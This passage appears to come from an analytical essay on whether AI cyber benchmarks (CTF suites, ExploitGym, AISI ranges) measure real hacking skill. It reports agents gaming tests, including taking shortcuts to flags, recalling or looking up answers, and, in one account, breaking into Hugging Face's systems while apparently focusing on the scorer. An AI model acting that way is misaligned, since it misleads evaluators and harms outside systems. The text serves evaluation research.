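The fall from 100% to 39% can't be used to measure memorisation, because the two percentages measure different things. The three rates for the newer version match 78, 11 and 23 successes in 200 attempts, or ten attempts at each flaw, so they are probably success rates for single attempts. The score comparable to the 100% is the share of flaws exploited at least once in five attempts. That share would be about 92% if Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw, and 39% if it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others. It could also be anywhere in between.

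The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI notes that some may not allow a model to run arbitrary code under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%. OpenAI could narrow the explanations for the difference in scores by publishing Astra's success rate for single attempts on the 41 older flaws. For now, the incident with CVE-2024-0517 is better evidence of contamination than that difference is.

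The newer version is more informative about the gap between the two models. Astra's rate is more than three times Sol's, even when Sol hits fewer limits, so Astra's lead can't come only from remembering more old flaws. During the test, Astra also found and used two V8 flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't have learned them from a published account.

Using recent flaws avoids overlap with specific flaws and writeups in the training data, but the target and the kind of task stay the same. Practice at exploiting hundreds of older V8 flaws would teach a model the engine's structure, the debugging tools and the usual route from a crash to running code. Much of that would help in an attack on Chrome, but less of it would help against, say, a bank's payment system. The test also can't be relied on for the next model, whose training data may include accounts of the June flaws.

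### Private suites

Evaluators can also write new tasks and keep them private. *CyScenarioBench* outlines the design of Irregular's benchmark of the same name, which takes this approach. The designers start from a real security incident and work out which decisions the attackers made and what constrained them. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires, and build a new environment in which a model can try those routes. They don't use published CTF challenges.

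In some scenarios, the model must extract login details from a meeting recording or persuade simulated employees who vary in caution. Monitoring tools respond to what the model does. A model can fail by losing track of which password opens which machine, pursuing a dead end for too long or setting off an alarm. It cannot make these mistakes in Night Porter or most other Jeopardy-style challenges.

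CyScenarioBench overlaps less with CTF training than a new set of puzzles would, because its tasks and solutions are private, they don't come from a public competition, and their format differs from that of an isolated puzzle. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Practice on ordinary CTF challenges is less likely to explain that rise than it would be to explain a similar rise on another CTF set. But if OpenAI also trained Astra on simulated networks, that training would overlap with the benchmark too.

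Irregular acknowledges that its scenarios are still artificial and that its measures of how errors build up are coarse. The suite is also small, with ten challenges in the Astra assessment.

SRE-Bench, another private test, gives a model compiled programs without their source code and asks it to work out what they do. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs, with varied settings and methods of protecting the code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The test was new to OpenAI's system cards, but Astra has already nearly saturated it. Because many tasks come from the same program, their results will tend to rise and fall together, so the test provides less independent evidence than 262 unrelated programs would.

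OpenAI's Sandbox Bench keeps the CTF format but uses real flaws in software such as file parsers and the runtimes that execute other programs. Each of its 22 challenges has a protected flag. In 21 of them, the flaw was previously unknown, so no writeup could exist. Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved one. Both models probably knew what a CTF flag was and how to submit one, so familiarity with the format is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The comparison doesn't show how much that familiarity contributed to Astra's ten successes.

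In 2024, AISI compared models' scores on public challenges with their scores on ten private ones and found that they did about as well on both. But if a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on ten challenges has a standard error of about 16 points, so memorisation could have raised the public scores by 10 or 20 points without AISI being able to tell. The comparison also assumes that the private and public challenges were equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee when experts write the private ones from scratch.

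Keeping a suite private also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks for errors and have to trust the evaluator's account of what the tasks require. The protection from privacy can also weaken as the suite is reused. When an evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's servers, the developer receives the text of each challenge and has to keep it out of later training. Even if it does, it can still choose training methods that raise its score if it sees the results on the same suite for every new model.

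### Live competitions

A live competition supplies challenges whose solutions nobody has published, and it lets evaluators compare AI systems with human teams. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) counted 192 online competitions between January and August 2025.

When several AI agents enter a competition, they distort the rankings if each has its own team account. If they share an account, a challenge that one agent solves appears as solved to all the others. Lee and colleagues put a program between the agents and the competition's server. The program keeps a separate record for each agent and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the organisers see one ordinary team.

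Lee and colleagues tested two agent designs with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in five live competitions. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Lee and colleagues suggest that contamination may have raised the benchmark score. But the two groups of challenges also differ in difficulty. NYU CTF Bench comes from a student competition, whereas the live events included SekaiCTF, which also supplied professional-level challenges to Cybench. Without a measure of difficulty, such as how many human teams solved each challenge, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to contamination.

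Lee and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of contamination within NYU CTF Bench. They repeated the test with an instruction to avoid pre-trained knowledge and rely only on reasoning. GPT-4.1's solved challenges fell from 26 to 17 out of 180, and Gemini's from 23 to 18. The researchers attribute the drop to less recall of known solutions. The combined difference, 14 successes in 360, is about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, so chance could account for it. The instruction could also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, although the researchers meant to allow that.

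Those models are now old, and stronger agents have done much better against people. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an agent that competed in an "AI vs Human" contest organised by the training company Hack The Box and Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. The agent solved 19 of 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges and ranked sixth overall in the first three hours, after which its developers paused it. Although the challenges were new, AI teams nearly saturated them in one afternoon. Several finished with almost the same number of points, so speed decided their ranking.

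The choice of model and scaffold strongly affects such rankings. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares 12 autonomous agents with the ten best human teams in a competition. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned enough points for second place in about four hours, at a cost of $95. With the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, the same scaffold earned less than a quarter as many points.

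Hack The Box made a more direct comparison at its NeuroGrid competition in November 2025, where human-only and AI-assisted teams faced the same 36 challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times faster, but one human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

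These figures measure what people can do with AI, so they don't isolate the models' own skill. The advantage may be smaller among the best teams because AI helps weaker players more. Stronger players may also have been more likely to join the AI-assisted side, which would inflate that side's lead across the whole field.

Hack The Box's 2026 competition illustrates the problem of self-selection. AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but in only 33 of the top 100. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, and the number of teams that completed every challenge rose from two to 15. But the challenges, participants and tools had changed, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused the improvement.

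Live challenges remove overlap with specific challenges and their writeups while the competition lasts, but a model may still have trained on earlier work from the same competition or authors. Many contests run every year, and CTF-Dojo includes older SekaiCTF challenges. A model trained on those could recognise the organisers' habits in the next edition. The test is also hard to repeat. A model released a month later would face the same challenges after players had published their solutions, so comparing the two models would require a new competition and a way to adjust for its difficulty.

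### Detecting exposure during reinforcement learning

Instead of writing new challenges, an evaluator could try to detect whether a model had trained on the old ones. Most detection methods check whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to a text, because a model learns to predict text in pretraining and tends to assign a higher probability to passages it has seen. RL leaves a weaker trace of this kind because the model trains on its own attempts, and the reward depends on whether they succeed, not on how closely they match a stored solution.

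*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-Critique, a method that uses a different sign of contamination. After RL, a model often settles on one way of solving a problem it has practised. Self-Critique tests how easily the model can switch to another approach.

1. **First answer.** The model solves the problem, always choosing its most likely next token. At each token, the researchers calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible tokens and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and higher when it is undecided.
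2. **Second answer.** The model sees its first answer and receives an instruction to solve the problem differently. The researchers record the entropy again.
3. **Comparison.** They calculate the cosine similarity between the two sequences of entropy values, which is high when the model is certain and uncertain at the same points. They multiply it by the length of the shorter answer divided by that of the longer one. A high score suggests that the model has practised the problem.

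Tao and colleagues tested Self-Critique by training models with RL on some problems and holding back others. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a problem used in training gets a higher score than one held back. Guessing gives 0.5. Self-Critique's average AUC over two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of logic puzzles was 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. A standard method based on the probability of the text had average AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53.

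That is an improvement, but an AUC of 0.70 means the method still ranks three in ten pairs of practised and unpractised problems the wrong way round, so it is too unreliable to determine whether a model trained on a particular challenge. The estimates are also imprecise. Each mathematics set contained only 15 practised and 15 unpractised problems, so an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.09.

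*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal layers instead of its answers. It found that RL on a problem makes the model's internal representations more sensitive to small changes in the input and concentrates them in fewer directions. *LaRA* combines these signs across layers to detect such training, and reports better detection than methods that use only the model's output. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it suits tests of open-weight models and developers' tests of their own models, but not outside evaluations of closed models.

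Self-Critique also doesn't detect practice on other problems of the same type, which matters more for CTFs than its error rate. For the logic puzzles, Tao and colleagues trained on some puzzles of a given type and generated more of the same type as the unpractised group, so a new puzzle would count as clean even if the model had practised the format thousands of times. The method looks for a difference between practised and unpractised problems, so its accuracy isn't affected when training improves performance equally on both. If it were applied to a model trained on Random-Crypto, even a perfect detector of this kind would classify the held-out challenges as clean, although they come from the same generator as the training set.

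Tao and colleagues tested answers to mathematics and logic problems, not attempts by agents. In a CTF attempt, the output of each command also affects what the model does next, so two attempts can diverge for reasons unrelated to training. Public challenges are a further difficulty because the model may have read their writeups in pretraining. In an experiment on GSM8K, Self-Critique detected RL exposure better on problems with weaker signs of earlier exposure.

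### Splitting by competition, author or technique

A new challenge can rule out memorisation of that challenge, but it usually belongs to the same task family as the training data. A developer would have to leave progressively larger parts of that family out of the training data to find out how much a model depends on it.

Leaving a whole competition out of the training data, including its earlier editions, removes the organisers' style, their reused code and their usual way of hiding flags. Authors often write for several competitions, though, so the developer would also need to leave out everything by anyone who wrote a test challenge. That requires records of who wrote each challenge, which many collections may lack.

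Leaving a technique out of training is stricter still. For instance, every challenge that depends on a certain encryption flaw would go into the test set, whoever wrote it. Bradway and colleagues did this with hiding places in Linux, which was relatively easy because each task used one technique that they had already labelled. A difficult CTF challenge may require four or five techniques, so someone would first have to decide which ones count when assigning it to the training or test set.

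Suppose a developer trains copies of a model with different parts of the CTF collection left out, and compares each copy's score before and after training. Using gains instead of final scores reduces the effect of differences in test difficulty.

| Left out of training | Gain on the challenges left out |
|---|---|
| Random challenges | 30 points |
| Whole competitions | 26 points |
| Whole competitions and their authors | 22 points |
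| Whole techniques, as well as their competitions and authors | 9 points |

Here, 8 of the 30 points depend on practice with the same competitions and authors. That practice is unlikely to help against a real target, which was not built for a contest. Another 13 points depend on having practised the same techniques. An attacker could use those techniques wherever the same weaknesses occur, so these points may still represent dangerous skill. The remaining 9 points carry over to unfamiliar techniques. They could come from better security reasoning, but also from greater familiarity with terminals, time limits and flags, which all the tests share.

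Only the developer can make such splits reliably, because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. An outside evaluator can usually split only by date, but it can change the format of its own tests, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did when they rewrote multiple-choice questions. An evaluator could take a new CTF challenge, remove the flag and the statement that a solution exists, and ask the model to review the program for security flaws. Some of the programs should have no planted flaw, so that a model can't score well by always reporting one. If CTF training raised a model's success on the original challenges by 20 points but on the reviews by only five, most of the gain would depend on the CTF format.

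## What transcripts show about how agents obtain flags

Even on an unpublished challenge, the checker only compares the submitted flag with the stored one. Most CTF evaluations don't score the trajectory, which records how the agent got the flag.

### Several routes to one flag

An agent could obtain the flag in Night Porter in at least five ways.

| Route | What the agent does | Would a new random flag for each attempt block it? |
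|---|---|---|
| The intended weakness | Notices the shift of three letters and reverses it | No |
| Another weakness | Uses a flaw in the container's software to gain administrator rights, then reads the stored answer | No |
| A guess | Tries garden words with five letters and three letters | Yes |
| Recall | Remembers the flag from a player's writeup | Yes, though the agent could still remember the method |
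| A fault in the setup | Opens a log file in which the set-up script has printed the flag | No |

A reward that depends only on the flag is the same for all five. Suppose that out of eight attempts, one breaks the cipher, two read the log file and five fail. Under GRPO, each of the three successes has an advantage of +1.29, so two attempts reinforce reading the log and only one reinforces breaking the cipher. Reading the log also takes fewer steps, so a penalty for each turn, like the one Bradway and colleagues used, would favour it even more.

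The damage depends on the shortcut. A remembered flag helps with only one challenge, and a lucky guess mostly teaches the model to submit guesses. Reading logs works on every challenge built by the same faulty script, including held-out ones, so the held-out score would rise even though the model had become no better at cryptography. The habit of looking for a second weakness would also carry over and could make the model a better attacker.

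### Tracing 1,056 flags

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, measured how often agents take each kind of route to a flag. They ran six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2) on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, the small CTFTiny collection and a Hack The Box set. In their scaffold, a planning agent assigned work to other agents, and each attempt could cost up to $3. Of 1,435 attempts, 47 could not be evaluated, and the other 1,388 produced 1,056 flags.

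Their auditing tool, CTF-ABACUS, puts the commands and outputs of all the agents into one sequence. It labels each step with a technique and a phase of a penetration test, such as information gathering or exploitation. It then looks for the first appearance of the flag and the first step that really attacks the target.

- If the flag comes from the target after an attack, the tool counts the attack as executed.
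- If the flag comes from the target without an attack, the tool counts it as exposed.
- If the flag comes from an outside source, the tool counts it as looked up.
- If the flag appears only in the model's reasoning, a person decides whether the model derived, remembered or guessed it.

An agent that solves Night Porter with a script would fall into the first group, and one that shifts the letters back in its reasoning would fall into the last. The person would mark the second agent's flag as derived.

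| Route | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed, with no attack shown | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked into the run, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Only 17 flags came from recall or lookup, so memorised answers explain very little of these models' success. But the audit also counts an agent as having executed an attack when it remembers the method from a writeup and carries it out, so it can't measure that kind of contamination or separate general skill from practice on similar puzzles.

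Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the trajectories independently, and the figures above use Claude's labels. Security researchers then judged 92 of the flags that had come from the target, without seeing the tool's labels. They agreed with 72 of the 77 executed-attack labels (93.5%) and 13 of the 15 exposure labels (86.7%), so the check on exposures covers very few cases. If the same error rates hold throughout, about 740 flags came from executed attacks instead of 770, which changes the overall result very little.

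A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack. Milner and colleagues had no reference solutions, so their tool checks whether the agent attacked the target in some way, not whether it exploited the weakness the challenge's author intended. On very easy challenges, reading the flag from a file may be the whole exercise. The researchers acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut in such cases. This probably matters most for InterCode-CTF, where a third of the tasks are general skills exercises.

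### Scores that count only executed attacks

When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, each model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. These are evidently percentage points, because the counts imply an overall fall from 76% to 55%. About two-fifths of that fall comes from excluding derived flags, which people had checked and found legitimate. With those included, the overall score would be 64%.

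The four benchmarks differed more than the models did. The table gives the median of the six models.

| Benchmark | Attempts that produced a flag | Flags with an executed attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

The stricter scoring also changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the old and new scores. With only six models, a few swaps between models with similar scores can lower the correlation that much. Milner and colleagues recommend treating the correction as a property of the benchmark, since the choice of model explained almost none of the variation.

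On Cybench, agents obtained 31% of the flags without an executed attack or a verified derivation. This figure may reflect the setup as much as Cybench itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, so a 36% success rate for newer models suggests that the cost limit or faulty targets kept them from solving more.

In one Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack and instead found the organisers' public repository, where a writeup gave the solution and the flag. In an InterCode-CTF task, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to run. It wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag from its reasoning. Since the intended attacks were impossible, the agents could only fail or take a shortcut. Checking that every target was reachable would have prevented both cases.

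Most challenges do not lead every agent to take a shortcut. Among the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, every captured flag came from an executed attack in 46.4%, none did in 13.3%, and only some did in 40.3%. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. Evaluators therefore can't assume from one model's successful trajectory that another model will solve the challenge in the same way.

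### Shortcuts as training data

Milner and colleagues argue that these hidden differences matter for training as well as scoring. They give the example of CTF-Dojo, where any trajectory that ended with a captured flag could become training data, however the agent obtained the flag.

The argument is plausible, but Milner and colleagues did not test it. If 16.2% of CTF-Dojo's flags were unsupported, as in their study, about 79 of its 486 trajectories would train the student model to use a shortcut. The real share could be quite different because CTF-Dojo used other models and gave them hints. Zhuo and colleagues could test the argument by auditing their trajectories, training a second student model without the unsupported ones, and comparing the two models.

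Simple filters are unlikely to separate flags obtained through executed attacks from unsupported ones. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28.2% of the flags with executed attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The command `strings`, which prints the readable text in a program, can be a sensible part of reverse engineering or a quick way to find a flag that somebody left exposed, depending on the steps that came before it.

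### ExploitGym's check on the route

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. Its definition of success includes a check on how the agent obtained the flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks. According to the Substack newsletter kenhuangus, the first packaged release has 869: 502 from ordinary programs, 181 from Chrome's V8 engine and 186 from the Linux kernel.

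Each task gives the agent source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn these into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. The exploit then goes through two checks.

1. **The flag.** The environment generates a secret at run time and puts it where the agent can't read it without those privileges. The agent can't remember this flag or find it in a writeup.
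2. **The judge.** Another agent reads the full trajectory and the exploit and decides whether the exploit used the flaw in the task. It rejects attempts that used an easier flaw or reproduced a published exploit.

Wang and colleagues also removed some faults that would have made the flag easy to reach. For instance, they disabled the built-in functions in V8's standard test program that read files and run system commands. A proxy limits internet access to a short list of sites for installing software.

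They gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard security protections switched off.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Share by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 64% |
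| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 22% |

Agents obtained 206 of the 575 flags, or 36%, by a route other than the intended flaw. This affects comparisons between models. Mythos Preview captured only 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31% more successes through the intended flaw.

### The model under test as its own judge

In the original study, Wang and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed. Two of the researchers had independently labelled a sample of 58 trajectories. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58 and the Claude judge on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw.

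Only the Claude judge assessed the 262 flags captured by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, in experiments that Anthropic ran. The judge's two errors in the sample came from 28 trajectories that had used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, it would have wrongly accepted about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes. Even at the top of the 95% interval for the error rate, around 24%, Mythos Preview would keep about 136 successes and stay ahead of GPT-5.5, assuming the judge was no more lenient towards Mythos Preview than towards the models in the sample.

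Anthropic has since moved further from the original procedure. It states in its Opus 5 card that the judge is always "the same model that is being evaluated", and repeats this in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model that misunderstands which flaw its exploit uses may well make the same mistake when it judges the exploit. A model may also be too generous to its own work. Because each model has a different judge, a gap between two models could come partly from one judge being stricter. The audit by Wang and colleagues doesn't show how large these effects are, since it tested neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5.1 as a judge.

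The flag limits the possible error, because even a lenient judge can't count a failed attack as a success. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported both flags and judged successes for Anthropic's models, so readers could see the most successes that the judge might have added. The charts in the two later cards show only judged successes.

An evaluator could automate part of the judge's work by running the finished exploit against a copy of the software that fixes only the intended flaw. If the exploit still works, it must use a different flaw. A failure would be less conclusive, because the fix might also have moved something in memory that the exploit relied on. ExploitBench makes this kind of comparison at its lower tiers, as Cheng and colleagues explain, but at the higher tiers it tests only what the exploit can do. That would explain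 how GPT-6 Astra got credit for one V8 flaw after exploiting another.

*ExploitGym* has 16 authors, seven of whom work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models the study compares. According to the paper, the academic authors designed the benchmark and its methods, while the industry partners commented on the design, gave access to models and helped run some experiments. Involving competing developers offers some protection against a design that favours one of them, but less against differences in how each developer runs its own model. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues, all writing for Anthropic, say that every model had identical prompts.

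### When an unintended route is real skill

Wang and colleagues regard unintended solves as an important sign of capability, because an attacker doesn't care whether a flaw is the one the evaluator intended, but they leave these solves out of the main score. Reading the trajectories, they found that agents most often came across a more powerful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. More rarely, an agent decided that the intended flaw was unusable and searched for a new one by reading the source code or feeding the program random inputs. Skilled human attackers also use both approaches.

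Other evaluations have produced similar results. *CyberGym* (2025) reports that agents asked to reproduce one vulnerability sometimes triggered a different one by accident. *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an early run in which OpenAI's agents claimed 200 exploits that gave them full control of a Linux machine. Human reviewers found that 20 of these used a previously unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. All 20 were dangerous, but counting them as successes would have misled OpenAI about which assigned flaws could be exploited. The company then added an independent check.

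An unintended route is evidence of real hacking skill if the same weakness could exist in a real target and the agent had to find or exploit it. A new flaw in current software clearly qualifies. A remembered flaw in an old version is useful only against people who haven't updated, and since ExploitGym uses old versions, some of its 206 unintended solves may rely on such flaws. An exposed flag is harder to classify, because intruders do search for passwords left in files, but a company's network has no counterpart to a log that prints the answer to a puzzle. Recalling or looking up a flag shows no hacking skill.

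Agents can also attack the test itself or systems outside it. *Inside ExploitGym* (Decipher, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on ExploitGym. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the models seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked. Such attacks take skill, but a benchmark score is a poor measure of it, because a model that breaks out of its test could get the same score as one that solves the task as intended.

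For a danger test, it makes sense to report intended solves and solves through other real flaws separately, and to discard the rest. GPT-5.5's result on ExploitGym would then be 120 intended solves, plus however many of the other 90 flags came from real flaws. A developer studying the effect of CTF training could make the same split before and after training. If most of the gain came from exposed flags, the model would have learned more about the test environments than about attacking software.

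## Whether CTF scores predict success on networks and real software

Checking how a model obtained each flag makes its CTF score more accurate, but the score still only measures performance on puzzles. Testing whether it predicts performance elsewhere requires giving the same models tasks that are less like CTF challenges. If CTF training has mostly taught a model the format, the model should do worse on those tasks than its CTF score suggests. If CTF scores have instead reached their ceiling, models with almost identical scores should differ widely on harder tasks.

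### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has built two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Each generation got further than the last. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

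The best single attempt on the company network completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. By that estimate, the last ten steps take more than half of the time, so step counts make the models look closer to finishing than they were. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

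The token budget also made a large difference. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, and performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. With that budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps instead of 9.8. Comparing models on a range is therefore fair only if they all have the same budget.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTF challenges. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025. It failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is little evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports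 that a newer version of the model completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### Comparing the two rankings

AISI has also run these models on its CTF suite, which it now calls its narrow cyber tasks. Results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
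|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% at expert level; later, all six of the longest tasks every time | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 attempts complete; later, 6 of 10 complete |
| GPT-5.5 | Five of the six longest tasks every time | 3 of 10 attempts complete |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with GLM-5.2 | 16 steps on average |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 | Level with Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |

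The five models rank in the same order on both tests, except that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 tie on the narrow tasks. Two unrelated rankings would agree this well about one time in 60. But newer and generally more capable models do better on almost any test, so this agreement would probably appear even if CTF scores contained no specific information about attacks on networks. Some of the gaps between models are also uncertain. The difference between 6 and 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts is only about 1.4 standard errors.

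Comparing models with similar CTF scores is more informative, because general ability is less likely to explain a difference in their network performance. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks. On the network, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the network, which AISI describes as behind the frontier in security even when it was new. Both open-weight models therefore did worse on the network than their CTF results suggested.

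Developers training these models more heavily on CTF-like tasks would explain this pattern, but two pairs are too few to establish that. If open-weight models had no systematic disadvantage on ranges, both pairs would still come out this way one time in four. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. AISI also didn't tune its software for the open-weight models, which may have held them back.

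Price also complicates the comparison. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got past the step where it usually stalls.

### Quizzes, puzzles and live opponents

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025), another comparison, tested older models on security quizzes, CTF challenges, cyber ranges and attack-defence matches, with less orderly results. The researchers work mainly for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that developed two of the tested models, alias0 and alias1.

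| Model | CyberMetric (quiz) | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 46% | 50% |
| alias1 | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| alias0 | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 10% | – |

Scores on the security knowledge quiz poorly predicted how well models performed security tasks. Qwen3-32B scored one point higher than GPT-5 on the quiz, but its success rate on Cybench was about a third of GPT-5's.

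Cybench scores did not reliably predict performance on the ranges either. Four models have scores on both tests. Of the six possible pairs, three rank in the same order on both tests, two rank in the opposite order, and one ties on the ranges. GPT-5 had the third-best Cybench score and the best range score, but its lead on the ranges is probably only one range out of ten. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also used a different agent design for each test, and some models may suit one design better than the other.

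All four models did better on these ranges than on Cybench, so a range is not always harder than a CTF challenge. The ten ranges come from public collections such as VulnHub, and some require little more than guessing a password and then exploiting a misconfigured program. The models' training data may also include the solutions, as it may include CTF writeups.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues emphasise a larger contrast, between scores of around 70% to 89% on quizzes and 20% to 40% in attack-defence matches. Each side in a match runs one attacking and one defending agent for 20 minutes, and scores points for capturing flags and keeping its own services running. The 20% to 40% figures are shares of machines won, so they depend on the opponent. Against alias1, GPT-5 won four of ten machines, lost two and tied four. Because of the four ties, the two models could win only six machines between them,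 however skilled they were. The agents also captured few flags, and their own services often malfunctioned or went down, which is better evidence of weakness.

These CTF results are now out of date. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's newer model, alias2, solved 25 of 33 Cybench challenges within three attempts, compared with 14 for alias1. It also reports that adding a strategic analysis of the attack to the agent's instructions raised the agent's success rate in 44 range tests from 20.0% to 42.9%. If that result holds up, changing the scaffold can matter more than the differences between most models in the table.

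### The missing defenders

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, show how quickly a set of CTF challenges can become too easy. Their research institute, RAND, had earlier given people up to eight hours to work on a set of challenges. Some could use chatbots from August 2025, but this made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

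Both the models and the software had changed, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting them run commands themselves. In at least one case, a model built on progress that another model had left on the target. In a test, such traces make the second model look more capable than it is, although an attacker could exploit them too. Resetting each target between attempts would remove them.

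Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled attackers can probably exploit many unpatched systems now, or will be able to very soon. That may be right, but the CTF results support it only if success on CTF challenges carries over to those systems, which the study didn't test.

They make a stronger case that evaluators need environments with active defenders, who can detect an attack and respond to it. CTF challenges are approaching saturation, and ranges without active defenders may soon follow. AISI acknowledges that its own ranges lack defenders and defensive software and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access.

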